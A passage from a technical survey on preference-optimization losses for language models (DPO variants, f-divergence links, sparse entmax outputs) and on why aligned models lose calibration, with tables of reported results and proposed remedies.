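| Chi-squared plus KL | t + log t | 11.3 | −3.2 | −∞ |

*Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) uses "link function" differently, to mean a function that keeps scores within the range a divergence allows.

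### When the derivation breaks

The argument about moving probability assumes that it can move in both directions. If a response has zero probability, training can add some but can't take any away. The response's gain then only has to be no greater than that of the others, so we know only an upper limit on its reward. Wang and colleagues account for this with an extra term that varies between responses and so doesn't cancel.

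A pure chi-squared penalty, with f(t) = ½(t − 1)², can lead to this situation. Take two responses, each with a reference probability of 0.5, and set β to 1. The table gives the best probability for the response with the higher reward:

| Difference in reward | KL | Chi-squared | Chi-squared plus KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.750 | 0.624 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 1 | 0.739 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 1 | 0.959 |

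Under chi-squared, reward differences of 2 and 5 lead to the same policy. The two ratios are 2 and 0 in both cases, so the link implies a difference of 2. If the true difference is 5, people prefer the better response 99.3 percent of the time, but the formula predicts 88.1 percent.

In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues prove that when the slope of f has a limit at zero, the derivation works if and only if that limit is minus infinity. This is equivalent to requiring that the best policy always give every response some probability, whatever the rewards. Wang and colleagues had required f to be convex (curving upward everywhere), but the proof shows that this isn't necessary.

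Suppose the best policy gave some response zero probability. Moving a tiny amount of probability to that response would lower the average reward by at most a fixed multiple of the amount moved. If the slope of f at zero is minus infinity, the penalty would fall by much more than that, so the policy wasn't the best. If the slope is finite, a large enough difference in reward outweighs the drop in penalty, and the best policy can give the response zero probability.

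The same kind of condition, applied to the slope of the entropy instead of the slope of f, determines whether an output normalization can produce zeros. When all reference probabilities are equal, the best policy under a chi-squared penalty is a sparsemax of the scaled rewards. *Sparse Markov Decision Processes with Causal Sparse Tsallis Entropy Regularization* (2017) derives a sparsemax policy in the same way for reinforcement learning. *A Regularized Approach to Sparse Optimal Policy in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a penalty to produce sparse policies.

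Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, wanted a chi-squared penalty for a different reason. It strongly discourages large increases in probability, which protects against errors in the estimated rewards of rare responses. To keep the derivation valid, they added the KL penalty back, which gives the link t + log t. Any positive weight on the logarithm is enough. They call the method chi-squared preference optimization (χPO). At β = 0.1, a reward advantage of 1 makes a very rare response only about 9 times as likely as under the reference model, compared with about 22,000 times under KL alone, as calculated earlier.

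### What a sparse output does to the loss

The theorem by Pipano and colleagues is about zeros in the best policy. Entmax at the output adds another source of zeros, because the model may give a response zero probability when the best policy would not. A response has zero probability if even one of its tokens is outside the support. If each token of a 200-token response has a 99.9 percent chance of being in the support, independently of the others, 18 percent of such responses have zero probability. At 99 percent per token, the share is 87 percent.

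What happens to the DPO loss depends on which response has zero probability:

| Response with zero probability | β · (m_c − m_r) | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected | +∞ | 0 |
| Chosen | −∞ | ∞ |
| Both | undefined | undefined |

When the rejected response has zero probability, the pair's loss is zero, so training on the pair no longer raises the probability of the chosen response. In software, computing the gradient would multiply zero by infinity, and the result could corrupt the whole update unless the developer removed the pair first.

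Problems can start before a probability reaches zero. Suppose training cuts one rejected token's probability to a ten-thousandth of its starting value, while the chosen response's probability stays the same. With β at 0.1, the DPO factor that weakens the gradient falls only from 0.5 to 0.285. But at α = 1.5, the effect of the token's logit on its log-probability grows about 100-fold, so the gradient on that logit is about 57 times as strong as at the start. Under softmax, it would be a little over half as strong as at the start. With α = 1.5, an ordinary training step could easily push the token out of the support.

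With a sparse output, whether both responses start with nonzero probability also depends on their source. Rafailov and colleagues recommend sampling both responses from the reference model or, if the data came from elsewhere, first fine-tuning a reference model on the chosen responses. Sampling would guarantee nonzero probability for both responses, but fine-tuning on the chosen responses would not guarantee it for the rejected ones.

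### Possible repairs

Nobody appears to have tested any of the following repairs in preference optimization of a language model with a sparse output.

The simplest option is to go back to RLHF with a separate reward model. Its objective stays finite even if the model being trained gives some responses zero probability. For example, if the reference gives two responses 0.5 each and the model gives them 1 and 0, the KL penalty is log 2, or 0.69. The model also never samples a response with zero probability, so every log-ratio in training is finite. Choi and colleagues used a sparse policy to search for prompts, which is a small-scale precedent for learning from rewards in this way. *Path Consistency Learning in Tsallis Entropy Regularized MDPs* (2018) describes another method for reinforcement learning problems where the best policy may give several actions zero probability.

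Another option is a link that stays finite at zero, such as the chi-squared link. No such link can recover the rewards, because the derivation fails when the limit at zero is finite, but it might still be a usable approximation. If only the rejected response has zero probability, the link understates the difference in reward, so training would keep raising the chosen response's probability for longer than it should. If the chosen response has zero probability, the loss is finite but provides no useful gradient.

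Mixing a little of the uniform distribution into the output has the same weakness. Spreading 0.1 percent of the probability over 100,000 tokens would give each token at least one in a hundred million. Every logarithm would then be finite, but a chosen token outside the original support would still get no gradient. Adding SFT with the entmax loss could help, since that loss has its largest gradient on correct tokens with zero probability.

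The entmax loss that Martins and colleagues used for language models could also replace the logarithm, with each token's log-probability becoming the negative of its entmax loss, summed over the tokens of a response. This loss is finite for every token, and at α = 1 the method is ordinary DPO. For a chosen and a rejected token after the same text, the difference between the two losses is the difference between their logits. A training step would then raise the chosen logit, lower the rejected one and leave the others unchanged. If the logits can move freely, the chosen token can't lose probability, a guarantee that otherwise fails under entmax. However, these scores are no longer log-probabilities, so the derivation from RLHF no longer applies. Once the two responses diverge, the entmax loss would also concentrate probability on likely tokens, as in the earlier calculation.

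Changing the outer part of the loss doesn't help much. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (Viano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the IPO loss as the squared distance between m_c − m_r and a target of 1/(2β). A rejected response with zero probability would make that loss infinite instead of zero. *Square χPO* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025), designed to handle wrong labels and protect privacy, uses the squared error of the predicted preference probability, which can't exceed 1. That would limit the loss from a chosen response with zero probability, but it wouldn't provide a gradient to raise that response's probability.

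### Other links in softmax models

The experiments with other links all used ordinary softmax models, so they show how much the preference loss affects the results when the output normalization stays the same, but not how any of these methods handles tokens with zero probability.

Wang and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on the Anthropic-HH preference data with several penalties. They measured how often the model ranked the chosen response above the rejected one, and how much 25 sampled responses to the same prompt overlapped in wording (self-BLEU, where lower means more varied):

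| Penalty | Accuracy | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| KL (DPO) | 67.2% | 0.880 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 66.8% | 0.878 |
| α-divergence at 0.5, between KL and forward KL | 61.7% | 0.841 |
| Forward KL | 54.3% | 0.834 |

The α here is unrelated to the one in entmax. With forward KL, outputs became somewhat more varied, but the model learned little about the preferences, since its accuracy was close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. Jensen–Shannon kept nearly all of the accuracy but added almost no variety.

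Huang and colleagues compared DPO with χPO on summaries of Reddit posts, using Pythia-1b. GPT-4o judged how often each model's summary beat a baseline:

| β | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

With the usual settings (β = 0.05 and one epoch), the difference is within the margin of error. χPO does better when training is long or the penalty is weak.

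They also give an example in which the extra term prevents likelihood displacement. The reference model gives a decent response a probability of 0.5, a poor one 0.4, and two rare ones 0.05 each. One rare response is excellent and the other is bad, but the dataset contains neither, and the model wrongly assigns the bad one the reward of the excellent one. At β = 0.2, DPO gives the bad response a probability of 0.53. Both responses in the dataset lose probability, with the decent one falling to 0.44 and the poor one to 0.03. With χPO, the bad response gets only 0.15, and the decent one rises to 0.70. The displacement comes from missing data and an incorrect reward estimate, and it would occur with any output normalization that can represent these probabilities.

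### Can a different link prevent displacement?

Pipano and colleagues propose a second condition, that f should have its minimum at a ratio of 1 or above. They first prove that the loss would be the same if the penalty covered only the responses in the dataset. In that version, moving probability to a response outside the dataset adds no penalty. If some outside response has a reward at least as high as those in the dataset, moving probability to it improves the objective until each response in the dataset is at or below the ratio where f is lowest.

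For KL, t · log t is lowest at t = 1/e, or about 0.37. Under this assumption about rewards, every optimal solution therefore gives the chosen and rejected responses each at most 37 percent of their reference probability. For χPO the limit is 57 percent. The assumption is mild because a prompt usually has only two responses in the dataset and countless others outside it.

However, the condition depends on how one writes f. Subtracting t − 1 from f moves the minimum of the KL function from 1/e to 1, but it changes neither the full penalty nor the DPO loss, because the ratios average 1 under the reference model and constants in the link cancel. A function that fails the condition and one that meets it can therefore give the same DPO loss, so the condition can't by itself identify the losses that cause displacement.

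To satisfy both conditions, Pipano and colleagues chose f(t) = ½(log t)², which gives the link (log t) / t and a loss they call SquaredPO. This is the DPO loss with each response's β divided by that response's ratio. If a response falls to a tenth of its reference probability, its β becomes ten times as large. The link peaks at a ratio of e, about 2.7. Above that, a higher probability lowers a response's score, so the loss pushes a chosen response's probability back down.

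They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the Reddit summaries with LoRA and a β of 0.01. GPT-4 compared each trained model's summaries with those of the starting model:

| Epochs | SquaredPO | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8% | 51.2% | 51.8% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 48.9% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 51.0% | 48.3% | 34.7% |

SquaredPO avoided the decline seen with DPO but hardly improved the summaries, since an unchanged model would score 50 percent. After one epoch, SquaredPO and DPO scored about the same on two general benchmarks, with 29.2 and 29.6 percent on length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 and 7.92 and 7.93 out of 10 on MT-Bench.

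Chosen responses still lost probability under SquaredPO, but much less than under DPO. Among the chosen responses whose probability fell in the first epoch, 99.6 percent kept losing probability in each of the next three epochs under DPO, compared with 4.2 percent under SquaredPO. For Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct trained on UltraFeedback, the figures were 35.6 percent under DPO and 1.6 percent under SquaredPO.

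A likely reason is that SquaredPO's gradient nearly vanishes much sooner at the same β. In a loss of this kind, the gradient falls by about 99 percent once the chosen response scores 5 higher than the rejected one. At β = 0.01, DPO reaches that point only when the two log-ratios differ by 500. If the chosen response keeps its reference probability, SquaredPO reaches it when the rejected response falls to about 1/107 of its reference probability, a log-ratio of −4.7.

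DPO with a larger β would also stop sooner, but Pipano and colleagues used the same β for all three methods. Huang and colleagues found that after four epochs DPO won 38.0 percent of comparisons at β = 0.05 and only 0.5 percent at β = 0.005, which suggests that the choice of β matters a great deal. Some of SquaredPO's advantage may therefore come from a stronger effective penalty, which DPO could also get by raising β and keeping the logarithm.

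## Is lost calibration after alignment a fault of the softmax?

An aligned model uses the same softmax as its base model, but the base model's probabilities are usually a much better guide to whether its answers are right. The softmax therefore can't be the whole cause of the lost calibration. It could still harm calibration more than another normalization would once alignment has changed the logits.

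### Calibration before and after alignment

The problem first became known in 2023 from OpenAI's GPT-4, which lost its good calibration after RLHF, according to Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*. Newer measurements on open models show the same pattern. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of six models on MMLU, a set of four-option questions from 57 subjects. They used the probability of the answer letter as the confidence. The table gives the ECE, with and without the chat template, the markers that show which text is the user's and which is the assistant's:

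| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned, no chat template | Instruction-tuned, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Instruction tuning also raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on average. After tuning, Gemma 3 4B was right 58 percent of the time. A model with that accuracy and 100 percent confidence in every answer would have an ECE of 0.42, so Gemma's confidence was close to 100 percent.

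*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang et al.) reports larger changes for free-form answers to factual questions. Across five pairs of models, the ECE was 0.017 to 0.097 before alignment and 0.262 to 0.400 after. Out of 22,267 questions, Qwen3-8B answered 50 wrongly with a confidence of at least 0.95 before alignment and 1,768 after. Accuracy also fell by 8 to 11 percentage points, which accounts for part of the rise in ECE.

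Huang and colleagues attribute most of the confident errors to the changed weights, but in their own comparison the chat template also accounts for a large share. Removing the template cut confident errors by 47 percent in Mistral 7B, 59 percent in Qwen3-8B and 83 percent in Llama 3 8B, though all three still made at least four times as many as their base models.

The loss of calibration varies between models. Xiao and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.142 to 0.201 in four aligned models, but they chose those models because they were badly calibrated. The official Llama 3.1 8B did reasonably well in their tests. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found worse calibration in every language tested, including languages that the tuning data probably didn't contain. All of these models are open and have at most 70 billion parameters, so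 the numbers may not apply to the strongest current models.

### Three kinds of confidence

These results are based on two measures of confidence: the probability of an answer letter, often rescaled across the options so that their probabilities add up to one, and the average token probability of a free-form answer. A third measure is the confidence a model states in its text, such as "90%" or "high".

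Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared several measures on the same six models. The table gives the average ECE:

| Measure of confidence | Base | Instruction-tuned, chat template |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer letter | 0.062 | 0.220 |
| Probability of "true" when asked if an answer is correct | 0.096 | 0.288 |
| Stated percentage | 0.393 | 0.608 |
| Stated in words, from "very low" to "very high" | 0.340 | 0.501 |

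The last three rows come from asking about every option in turn, including the wrong ones. Only one option in four is right, so a model that fully endorsed every option would have an ECE of 0.75. Gemma 3 4B's stated percentages had an ECE close to this, 0.713. Stated confidence was already poorly calibrated in the base models, and alignment made it worse.

The measures can also move in opposite directions. In the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, adding the chat template raised the ECE of the answer letter from 0.118 to 0.167 but lowered the ECE of "true" from 0.280 to 0.233. *Direct Confidence Alignment* (Zhang, Mayowa et al., 2025) found only weak rank correlations, from 0.19 to 0.34, between stated confidence and the probability of the answer letter in three models. It tried to bring the two together with DPO, and the average gap fell from 10 to 5 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B but rose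 from 23 to 49 in Mistral 7B.

Changing the output normalization would directly change the probability the model assigns to an answer letter, but would affect a stated percentage only indirectly, by making the model more or less likely to write a particular number.

*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) distinguishes calibration of the next token from calibration of answers to questions, and reports that both reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning harm calibration. If a model's reasoning ends with "so the answer must be B", the answer letter that follows is almost certain to be B, even if the reasoning has a 40 percent chance of being wrong. A probability near 1 is then correct as a prediction of the text, and no normalization could make it measure whether the reasoning is right.

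### Why do aligned models become overconfident?

One explanation concerns what each loss rewards. *Know When You're Wrong* points out that cross-entropy is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data, while reinforcement learning and DPO have no such target. Suppose a model has narrowed a question down to two answers, and that for questions like this one A is right 70 percent of the time and B 30 percent. The best probability for A depends on the objective:

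| Objective | Best probability for A |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.70 |
| Reward of 1 for a right answer, no KL penalty | 1 |
| The same reward with a KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 0.982 |
| DPO, if 70 percent of raters choose A, β = 0.1 | 0.9998 |

The last two rows assume that the reference model gives both answers equal probability. The DPO figure follows from the formulas for RLHF, which give a ratio between the two probabilities of (0.7 / 0.3)^(1/β), or about 4,800. All of these targets come from the objective, so a model with a sparse output would have the same targets.

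Huang and colleagues tested part of this explanation by limiting how far DPO could widen the gap between chosen and rejected responses. In Mistral 7B, this reduced confident errors by up to 35 percent compared with ordinary DPO, though most remained. The softmax stayed in place, so the loss was responsible for at least the errors that were eliminated.

Xiao and colleagues emphasize that aligned models collapse onto one option. If 70 percent of raters prefer one response, the trained model may favor it almost every time. They argue that this tendency carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model strongly favors one letter whether or not it is right. The softmax could contribute to this collapse through the squeezing effect, which moves probability to the most likely token when training pushes down an unlikely one. But the table shows that the objective alone can produce it, and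 Xiao and colleagues did not measure the two causes separately.

SFT can also raise confidence before any preference training. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, found that calibration became considerably worse after instruction tuning. They tested label smoothing, which lowers the target for the correct token to slightly below 1 and spreads the rest over the other tokens. It helped, but much less in some settings, which they explain by the size of the hidden vector and the vocabulary. Those are properties of the output layer that a new normalization would not change.

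Other results on SFT point the other way. In *Know When You're Wrong*, SFT on seven tasks cut the average ECE of an already aligned Qwen3-4B from 0.163 to 0.034. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) compared 216 combinations of model, task and confidence measure before and after SFT, and found that confidence became a worse guide to quality in 112 and a better one in 104. Differences in training data are a likely reason for the disagreement. SFT on questions like those in the test teaches the model how often each kind of answer is right, while general instruction data mostly teaches it how to respond.

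A sparse normalization such as entmax probably wouldn't prevent SFT from raising confidence too far. Unlike cross-entropy, the entmax loss stops pushing the logits apart once the correct token is far enough ahead, but by then that token's probability is already exactly 1.

The last explanation is that models overrate their own responses. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed instruction-tuned models the same answer either as their own earlier response or as part of the user's message, then asked how likely it was to be correct. Confidence in the model's "own" answer was 16 percentage points higher when measured by the probability of "true", and 27 points higher when stated in words. Presenting the answer as the user's lowered the ECE by 0.10 and 0.26 respectively. The weights, the output layer and the softmax were identical in both conditions, so the difference must come from how the network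 processes the text. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also cite a finding by Leng and colleagues that reward models tend to give higher scores to confident-sounding responses, whether or not they are right. Both effects would remain under a different normalization.

### Can one temperature repair the damage?

In temperature scaling, developers fit a single temperature for the whole model on questions with known answers. The model's top answer stays the same. If one temperature restored calibration, alignment would have done little more than stretch the logits. Xiao and colleagues fitted temperatures on a mixture of three question sets, then measured the ECE on new questions from the same sets and on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions:

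| Model | Aligned | With one temperature | Aligned, ARC-Challenge | With one temperature, ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu 8B | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.121 | 0.068 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.085 | 0.022 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.133 | 0.116 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.132 | 0.099 |

On average, a single temperature removed 54 percent of the error on familiar question sets and 35 percent on the new one. The scale of the logits is therefore much of the problem, but not all of it. It can explain more in ordinary classifiers. *Probability Bounding* (Atarashi, Oyama and colleagues, 2025) reports that a single temperature reduced the ECE of an image classifier from 0.215 to 0.026, and a temperature that varied with the input reduced it to 0.015.

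A single temperature cannot calibrate a model in every subject when the same logits correspond to different accuracies. Suppose a model answers two-option questions with a confidence of 0.95 every time, and is right 80 percent of the time in history but only 60 percent in law. Calibrating it requires a temperature of 2.1 for history and 7.3 for law. A temperature of 3.5 gives both subjects a confidence of 0.70. With equal numbers of questions, the overall ECE is then zero, although the model is underconfident in history and overconfident in law. Entmax would have the same problem, because any function of the logits gives the same output for the same logits.

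*Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) fitted a separate temperature for each of the 57 MMLU subjects. For Gemma 3 12B, the average ECE fell from 0.237 to 0.098. It is hard to say how much of the remaining error is real, because with 100 questions spread evenly over the bins, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of around 0.1 by chance.

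Luo and colleagues' own method needs no answer key. It chooses the temperature that brings the aligned model's probabilities closest to those of the pretrained model, which are usually well calibrated. Doing this on all questions makes the aligned model underconfident. For example, suppose the aligned model strongly prefers A and treats the other three options equally, while the pretrained model gives A only 20 percent. No temperature can take A below 25 percent, so the best fit is an infinite temperature. The method therefore uses only questions on which both models choose the same answer. This lowered the ECE of Gemma 3 12B to 0.086, slightly better than with the answer key. The two models don't have to be related. With a pretrained Gemma as the reference, the ECE of OpenAI's GPT-4o on medical questions fell from 0.212 to 0.070.

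Low calibration error doesn't guarantee a useful confidence score. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) fitted a temperature to the stated confidence of a model trained by reinforcement learning on medical questions. The best-fitting temperature was about 48, which turns a stated confidence of 0.95 into 0.515. It compressed the model's stated values from a range of 0.5 to 1 into a range of 0.50 to 0.62. Rescaling removed the overconfidence but didn't make the model better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

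The model's ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones is the more serious limit for any replacement of the softmax after training. With two options, softmax, entmax and sparsemax never give a larger logit gap a lower confidence, so none of them can reverse the order if the model has a larger gap on a question it gets wrong than on one it gets right. The usual measure of this ability is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Huang and colleagues sampled several answers per question and used the answers' agreement in meaning as the confidence. The AUROC was 0.78 for base models and 0.51 for aligned ones, barely better than guessing. *Know When You're Wrong* used other confidence measures, answer probabilities and the models' yes-or-no judgments of their own answers, and found average AUROCs of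 0.75 to 0.81 for five aligned models.

A related skill is sampling from a distribution specified in the prompt. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) compared adjusting the sampling temperature with fine-tuning as ways to improve this skill. Ten of twelve models matched the target distribution less closely than their fine-tuned versions did, even with the best temperature for each prompt, chosen after seeing the results.

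### Further training with the same softmax

Xiao and colleagues also tried calibration-aware fine-tuning, which in its basic form is SFT on 3,000 multiple-choice questions with their correct answers. It reduced the ECE of the four aligned models from 0.142–0.201 to 0.024–0.065, and accuracy rose slightly. On ARC-Challenge, the ECE fell to 0.023–0.069. In comparisons of general responses, the fine-tuned models did about as well as the originals.

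These models kept their softmax, so the softmax does not prevent an aligned model from being well calibrated. But the result covers only multiple-choice questions, and half of the test questions came from the same sets as the training questions.

Calibration and accuracy can also diverge. A second version of the method also trained on the question text. For the Tulu model, it raised accuracy from 62 to 83 percent but left an ECE of 0.090, compared with 0.024 for the basic version. Training on calibration error alone brought the ECE almost to zero by driving the model toward random guessing. A model that guesses randomly among four options is useless but perfectly calibrated, because it gives each option 25 percent and is right a quarter of the time.

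*Know When You're Wrong* obtained its improvement in a similar way but, as a precaution, trained the model on its own correct solutions for mathematics and open questions. When the model trained instead on the original solutions to a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 92.5 to 83.1 percent. SFT improved the ranking of the confidences as well as their scale, raising the average AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879.

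### Are sparse and sigmoid outputs better calibrated?

No published study seems to have measured the calibration of an aligned language model with a sparse output. The closest evidence comes from translation. *Smoothing and Shrinking the Sparse Seq2Seq Search Space* trained small transformers with softmax and with entmax at α = 1.5, and measured the ECE of the most likely next token:

| Direction | Softmax | Entmax | Softmax, label smoothing | Entmax, label smoothing |
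|---|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 0.146 | 0.123 | 0.078 | 0.049 |
| English to German | 0.149 | 0.110 | 0.077 | 0.039 |
| Japanese to English | 0.186 | 0.147 | 0.116 | 0.099 |
| English to Japanese | 0.167 | 0.147 | 0.095 | 0.098 |
| Romanian to English | 0.166 | 0.133 | 0.102 | 0.102 |
| English to Romanian | 0.188 | 0.152 | 0.125 | 0.123 |

Without label smoothing, entmax was better calibrated than softmax in all six translation directions and reduced the average calibration error by 19 percent. Label smoothing with an ordinary softmax reduced it by 41 percent. When both models used smoothing, entmax had a clear advantage in only three directions. The comparison did not include a softmax with a fitted temperature, which might have done better than either. Entmax also produced somewhat better translations, so part of its advantage may come from higher accuracy rather than lower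 confidence.

The usual form of label smoothing penalizes the KL divergence from a uniform distribution, which is infinite if any token has zero probability. The paper instead changes the target and keeps the entmax loss. With a vocabulary of four tokens and 10 percent smoothing, the target is 0.925 for the correct token and 0.025 for each of the others. This makes the output less sparse, but on average at most 9 percent of the vocabulary had nonzero probability.

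Pu and colleagues prove that sparsemax and entmax are "top-k calibrated", meaning that the best solution under these losses puts the classes in the right order. This differs from the calibration discussed in this section, where a probability of 0.8 means being right 80 percent of the time.

Atarashi and colleagues changed the normalization of trained classifiers by setting a floor and a ceiling for every probability. If the ceiling is 0.5, the earlier distribution of 0.60, 0.30, 0.09 and 0.01 becomes 0.50, 0.375, 0.1125 and 0.0125. Their method learns both limits from validation data. For a text classifier, the limits reduced the ECE from 0.290 to 0.120, but scaling with a single temperature reduced it to 0.062. Using both reduced it to 0.058. The limits made no difference to an image classifier that was already slightly underconfident.

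*Revisiting One-vs-All Classifiers for Predictive Uncertainty and Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (2020) reports that image classifiers with separate sigmoids were consistently better calibrated on distorted images than those with a softmax, especially when the distortions were strong. One reason may be that a model with separate sigmoids can give every class a low probability, whereas softmax probabilities must add up to one.

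The top score is a misleading measure of confidence when two classes both score high. If one scores 0.90 and another 0.85, the top score suggests high confidence even though the two are nearly tied. *SLOVA* (2022) therefore defines confidence as the probability that one class applies and the others don't. In this example, that is 0.90 × 0.15, or 0.135.

Dinh and Niehues found that adding a sigmoid output to language models predicted the correctness of answers better than the softmax did, on both mathematics and general questions. They wanted to correct the underconfidence that comes from dividing probability between equally good wordings. Sparsemax and entmax would have to divide it too, because their probabilities must also add up to one. But this underconfidence works against the overconfidence that alignment causes.

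### How exact zeros can make overconfidence worse

Log loss, the average cross-entropy over a set of questions, has the same weakness as perplexity: it becomes infinite if the model gives zero probability to even one right answer. The Brier score can't exceed 1, because it is the average squared difference between the confidence in an answer and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Martins and colleagues also use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two distributions with their average and is also bounded. ECE is finite too, but it usually measures only the top answer, so it doesn't show which other answers the model gave zero probability.

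Here is a case in which a sparse output is more overconfident than a softmax. Three models answer two-option questions with a confidence of 0.80 and are right 80 percent of the time. This takes a logit gap of 1.39 with softmax, 0.89 with entmax at α = 1.5, and 0.60 with sparsemax. All three have a Brier score of 0.16 and a log loss of 0.50. Now suppose that alignment doubles every gap and leaves the answers unchanged:

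| Output | New confidence | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.941 | 0.141 | 0.180 | 0.62 |
| Entmax, α = 1.5 | 0.990 | 0.190 | 0.196 | 0.93 |
| Sparsemax | 1 | 0.200 | 0.200 | infinite |

The sparsemax gap is now 1.2, past the point where one option gets all the probability. *Sparse Activations as Conformal Predictors* notes that every entmax with α above 1 has a finite scale beyond which stretching the logits no longer changes the output. This saturation also erases differences between questions. If the models had rightly been 95 percent confident on some easier questions, the softmax would now give those 0.997 and the harder ones 0.941, while sparsemax would give 1 to both.

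The logits still contain the difference, and a temperature of 2 would restore all three models. Finding that temperature is harder for sparsemax. Its log loss is infinite at every temperature up to 1.2, and its Brier score doesn't change in that range, so a gradient search that starts at 1 can't make progress. A developer would have to try a range of temperatures instead. The example also assumes that alignment stretches the logits equally under all three outputs. In the translation results, entmax was better calibrated than softmax, which shows that training can lead to logits for which a sparse output is less overconfident.

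## How far can the side effects be reduced while keeping the softmax?

Several research groups have tried to reduce the side effects of preference training without replacing the softmax. They changed the loss, the way training computes updates, or the supervised fine-tuning that comes first. Most of these changes need little extra computation and work on existing models, so a new output normalization would have to reduce the side effects further to justify replacing the softmax.

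### Weakening the push on rejected responses

One simple remedy multiplies the rejected response's term in the DPO loss by a number f between 0 and 1:

−log σ(β · (m_c − f · m_r))

The gradient then pushes the rejected response down only f times as hard as it pushes the chosen response up. In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) use the same f for every pair, either fixed or changing steadily during training. They prove that, compared with a DPO step, this helps the chosen response whenever the two responses' gradients point in similar directions. In a Llama 3 8B model, this was true of 71 percent of UltraFeedback pairs. However, the gap between the two responses is usually smaller than with DPO.

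After one epoch with f = 0.95, Llama 3 8B had a perplexity of 4.5 on chosen responses, compared with 19.0 after DPO. One reason may be that f penalizes the model for lowering the log-probabilities of both responses together. If both fall by 300, the gap in DPO's loss stays the same, but with f = 0.95 it shrinks by 15. General quality changed much less. On MT-Bench, Llama scored 6.74 out of 10 with its best fixed f (0.9), against 6.51 with DPO, but Qwen 2 7B scored slightly worse with the same f than with DPO.

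*MaPPO* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sets f separately for each pair, to the difference between the two responses' scores from a reward model. In one example, two correct answers to an arithmetic question score 0.95 and 0.91, so f is 0.04 and training hardly pushes the second answer down. DPO lowered the log-probability of the chosen answer from −14.3 to −121.5, whereas MaPPO raised it to −10.4. This is a single example, but Mistral-7B-Instruct also had a higher win rate on AlpacaEval 2 with MaPPO (30.6 percent) than with DPO (18.2 percent).

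Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, let the factor depend on how likely the rejected response currently is. Their method, Gate-DPO, uses

g = σ(50 · (s − τ))

in place of f. In the sequence-level version, s is the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities and τ is 0.10. A rejected response with an s of 0.30 gets a factor of almost 1, one at 0.10 gets 0.5, and one at 0.05 gets 0.08. The token-level version looks only at the response's least likely tokens and sets s to the 10th percentile of the token probabilities. With its τ of 0.005, the factor never drops below 0.44.

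The factor also makes the push on the chosen response last longer. Suppose the rejected response's log-probability has fallen by 30, the chosen response's has not changed, and β is 0.1. Under DPO, the push on both responses has shrunk to about 9 percent of its starting strength. With g = 0.1, the push on the rejected response is almost equally weak, but the push on the chosen response is still 85 percent of its starting strength. Part of Gate-DPO's benefit may therefore come from extra training on chosen responses, which an added SFT term would also provide.

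### Setting targets for the gap

IPO trains the gap, m_c − m_r, toward a fixed target of 1/(2β), which is 5 at β = 0.1, and shrinks it if it grows larger. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) explains that this keeps the ratio between the two probabilities close to the reference model's, which DPO does not do. IPO uses the same target for every pair, which, according to *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025), strengthens the training signal for pairs that are hard to tell apart and weakens it for easy ones.

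But IPO controls only the gap. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO doesn't keep either response close to its reference probability. If the chosen response's log-probability falls by 10 and the rejected one's by 15, the IPO loss is zero.

Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Cal-DPO*, give each response its own target by adding two terms to the DPO loss:

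(m_c − 1/(2β))² + (m_r + 1/(2β))²

At β = 0.1, these terms pull the chosen response's log-ratio toward 5 and the rejected one's toward −5. In the case where IPO's loss is zero, they add 225 + 100 = 325 to the loss and push both log-ratios back up. The "calibration" in the method's name refers to the scale of the rewards, not to whether confidence matches accuracy.
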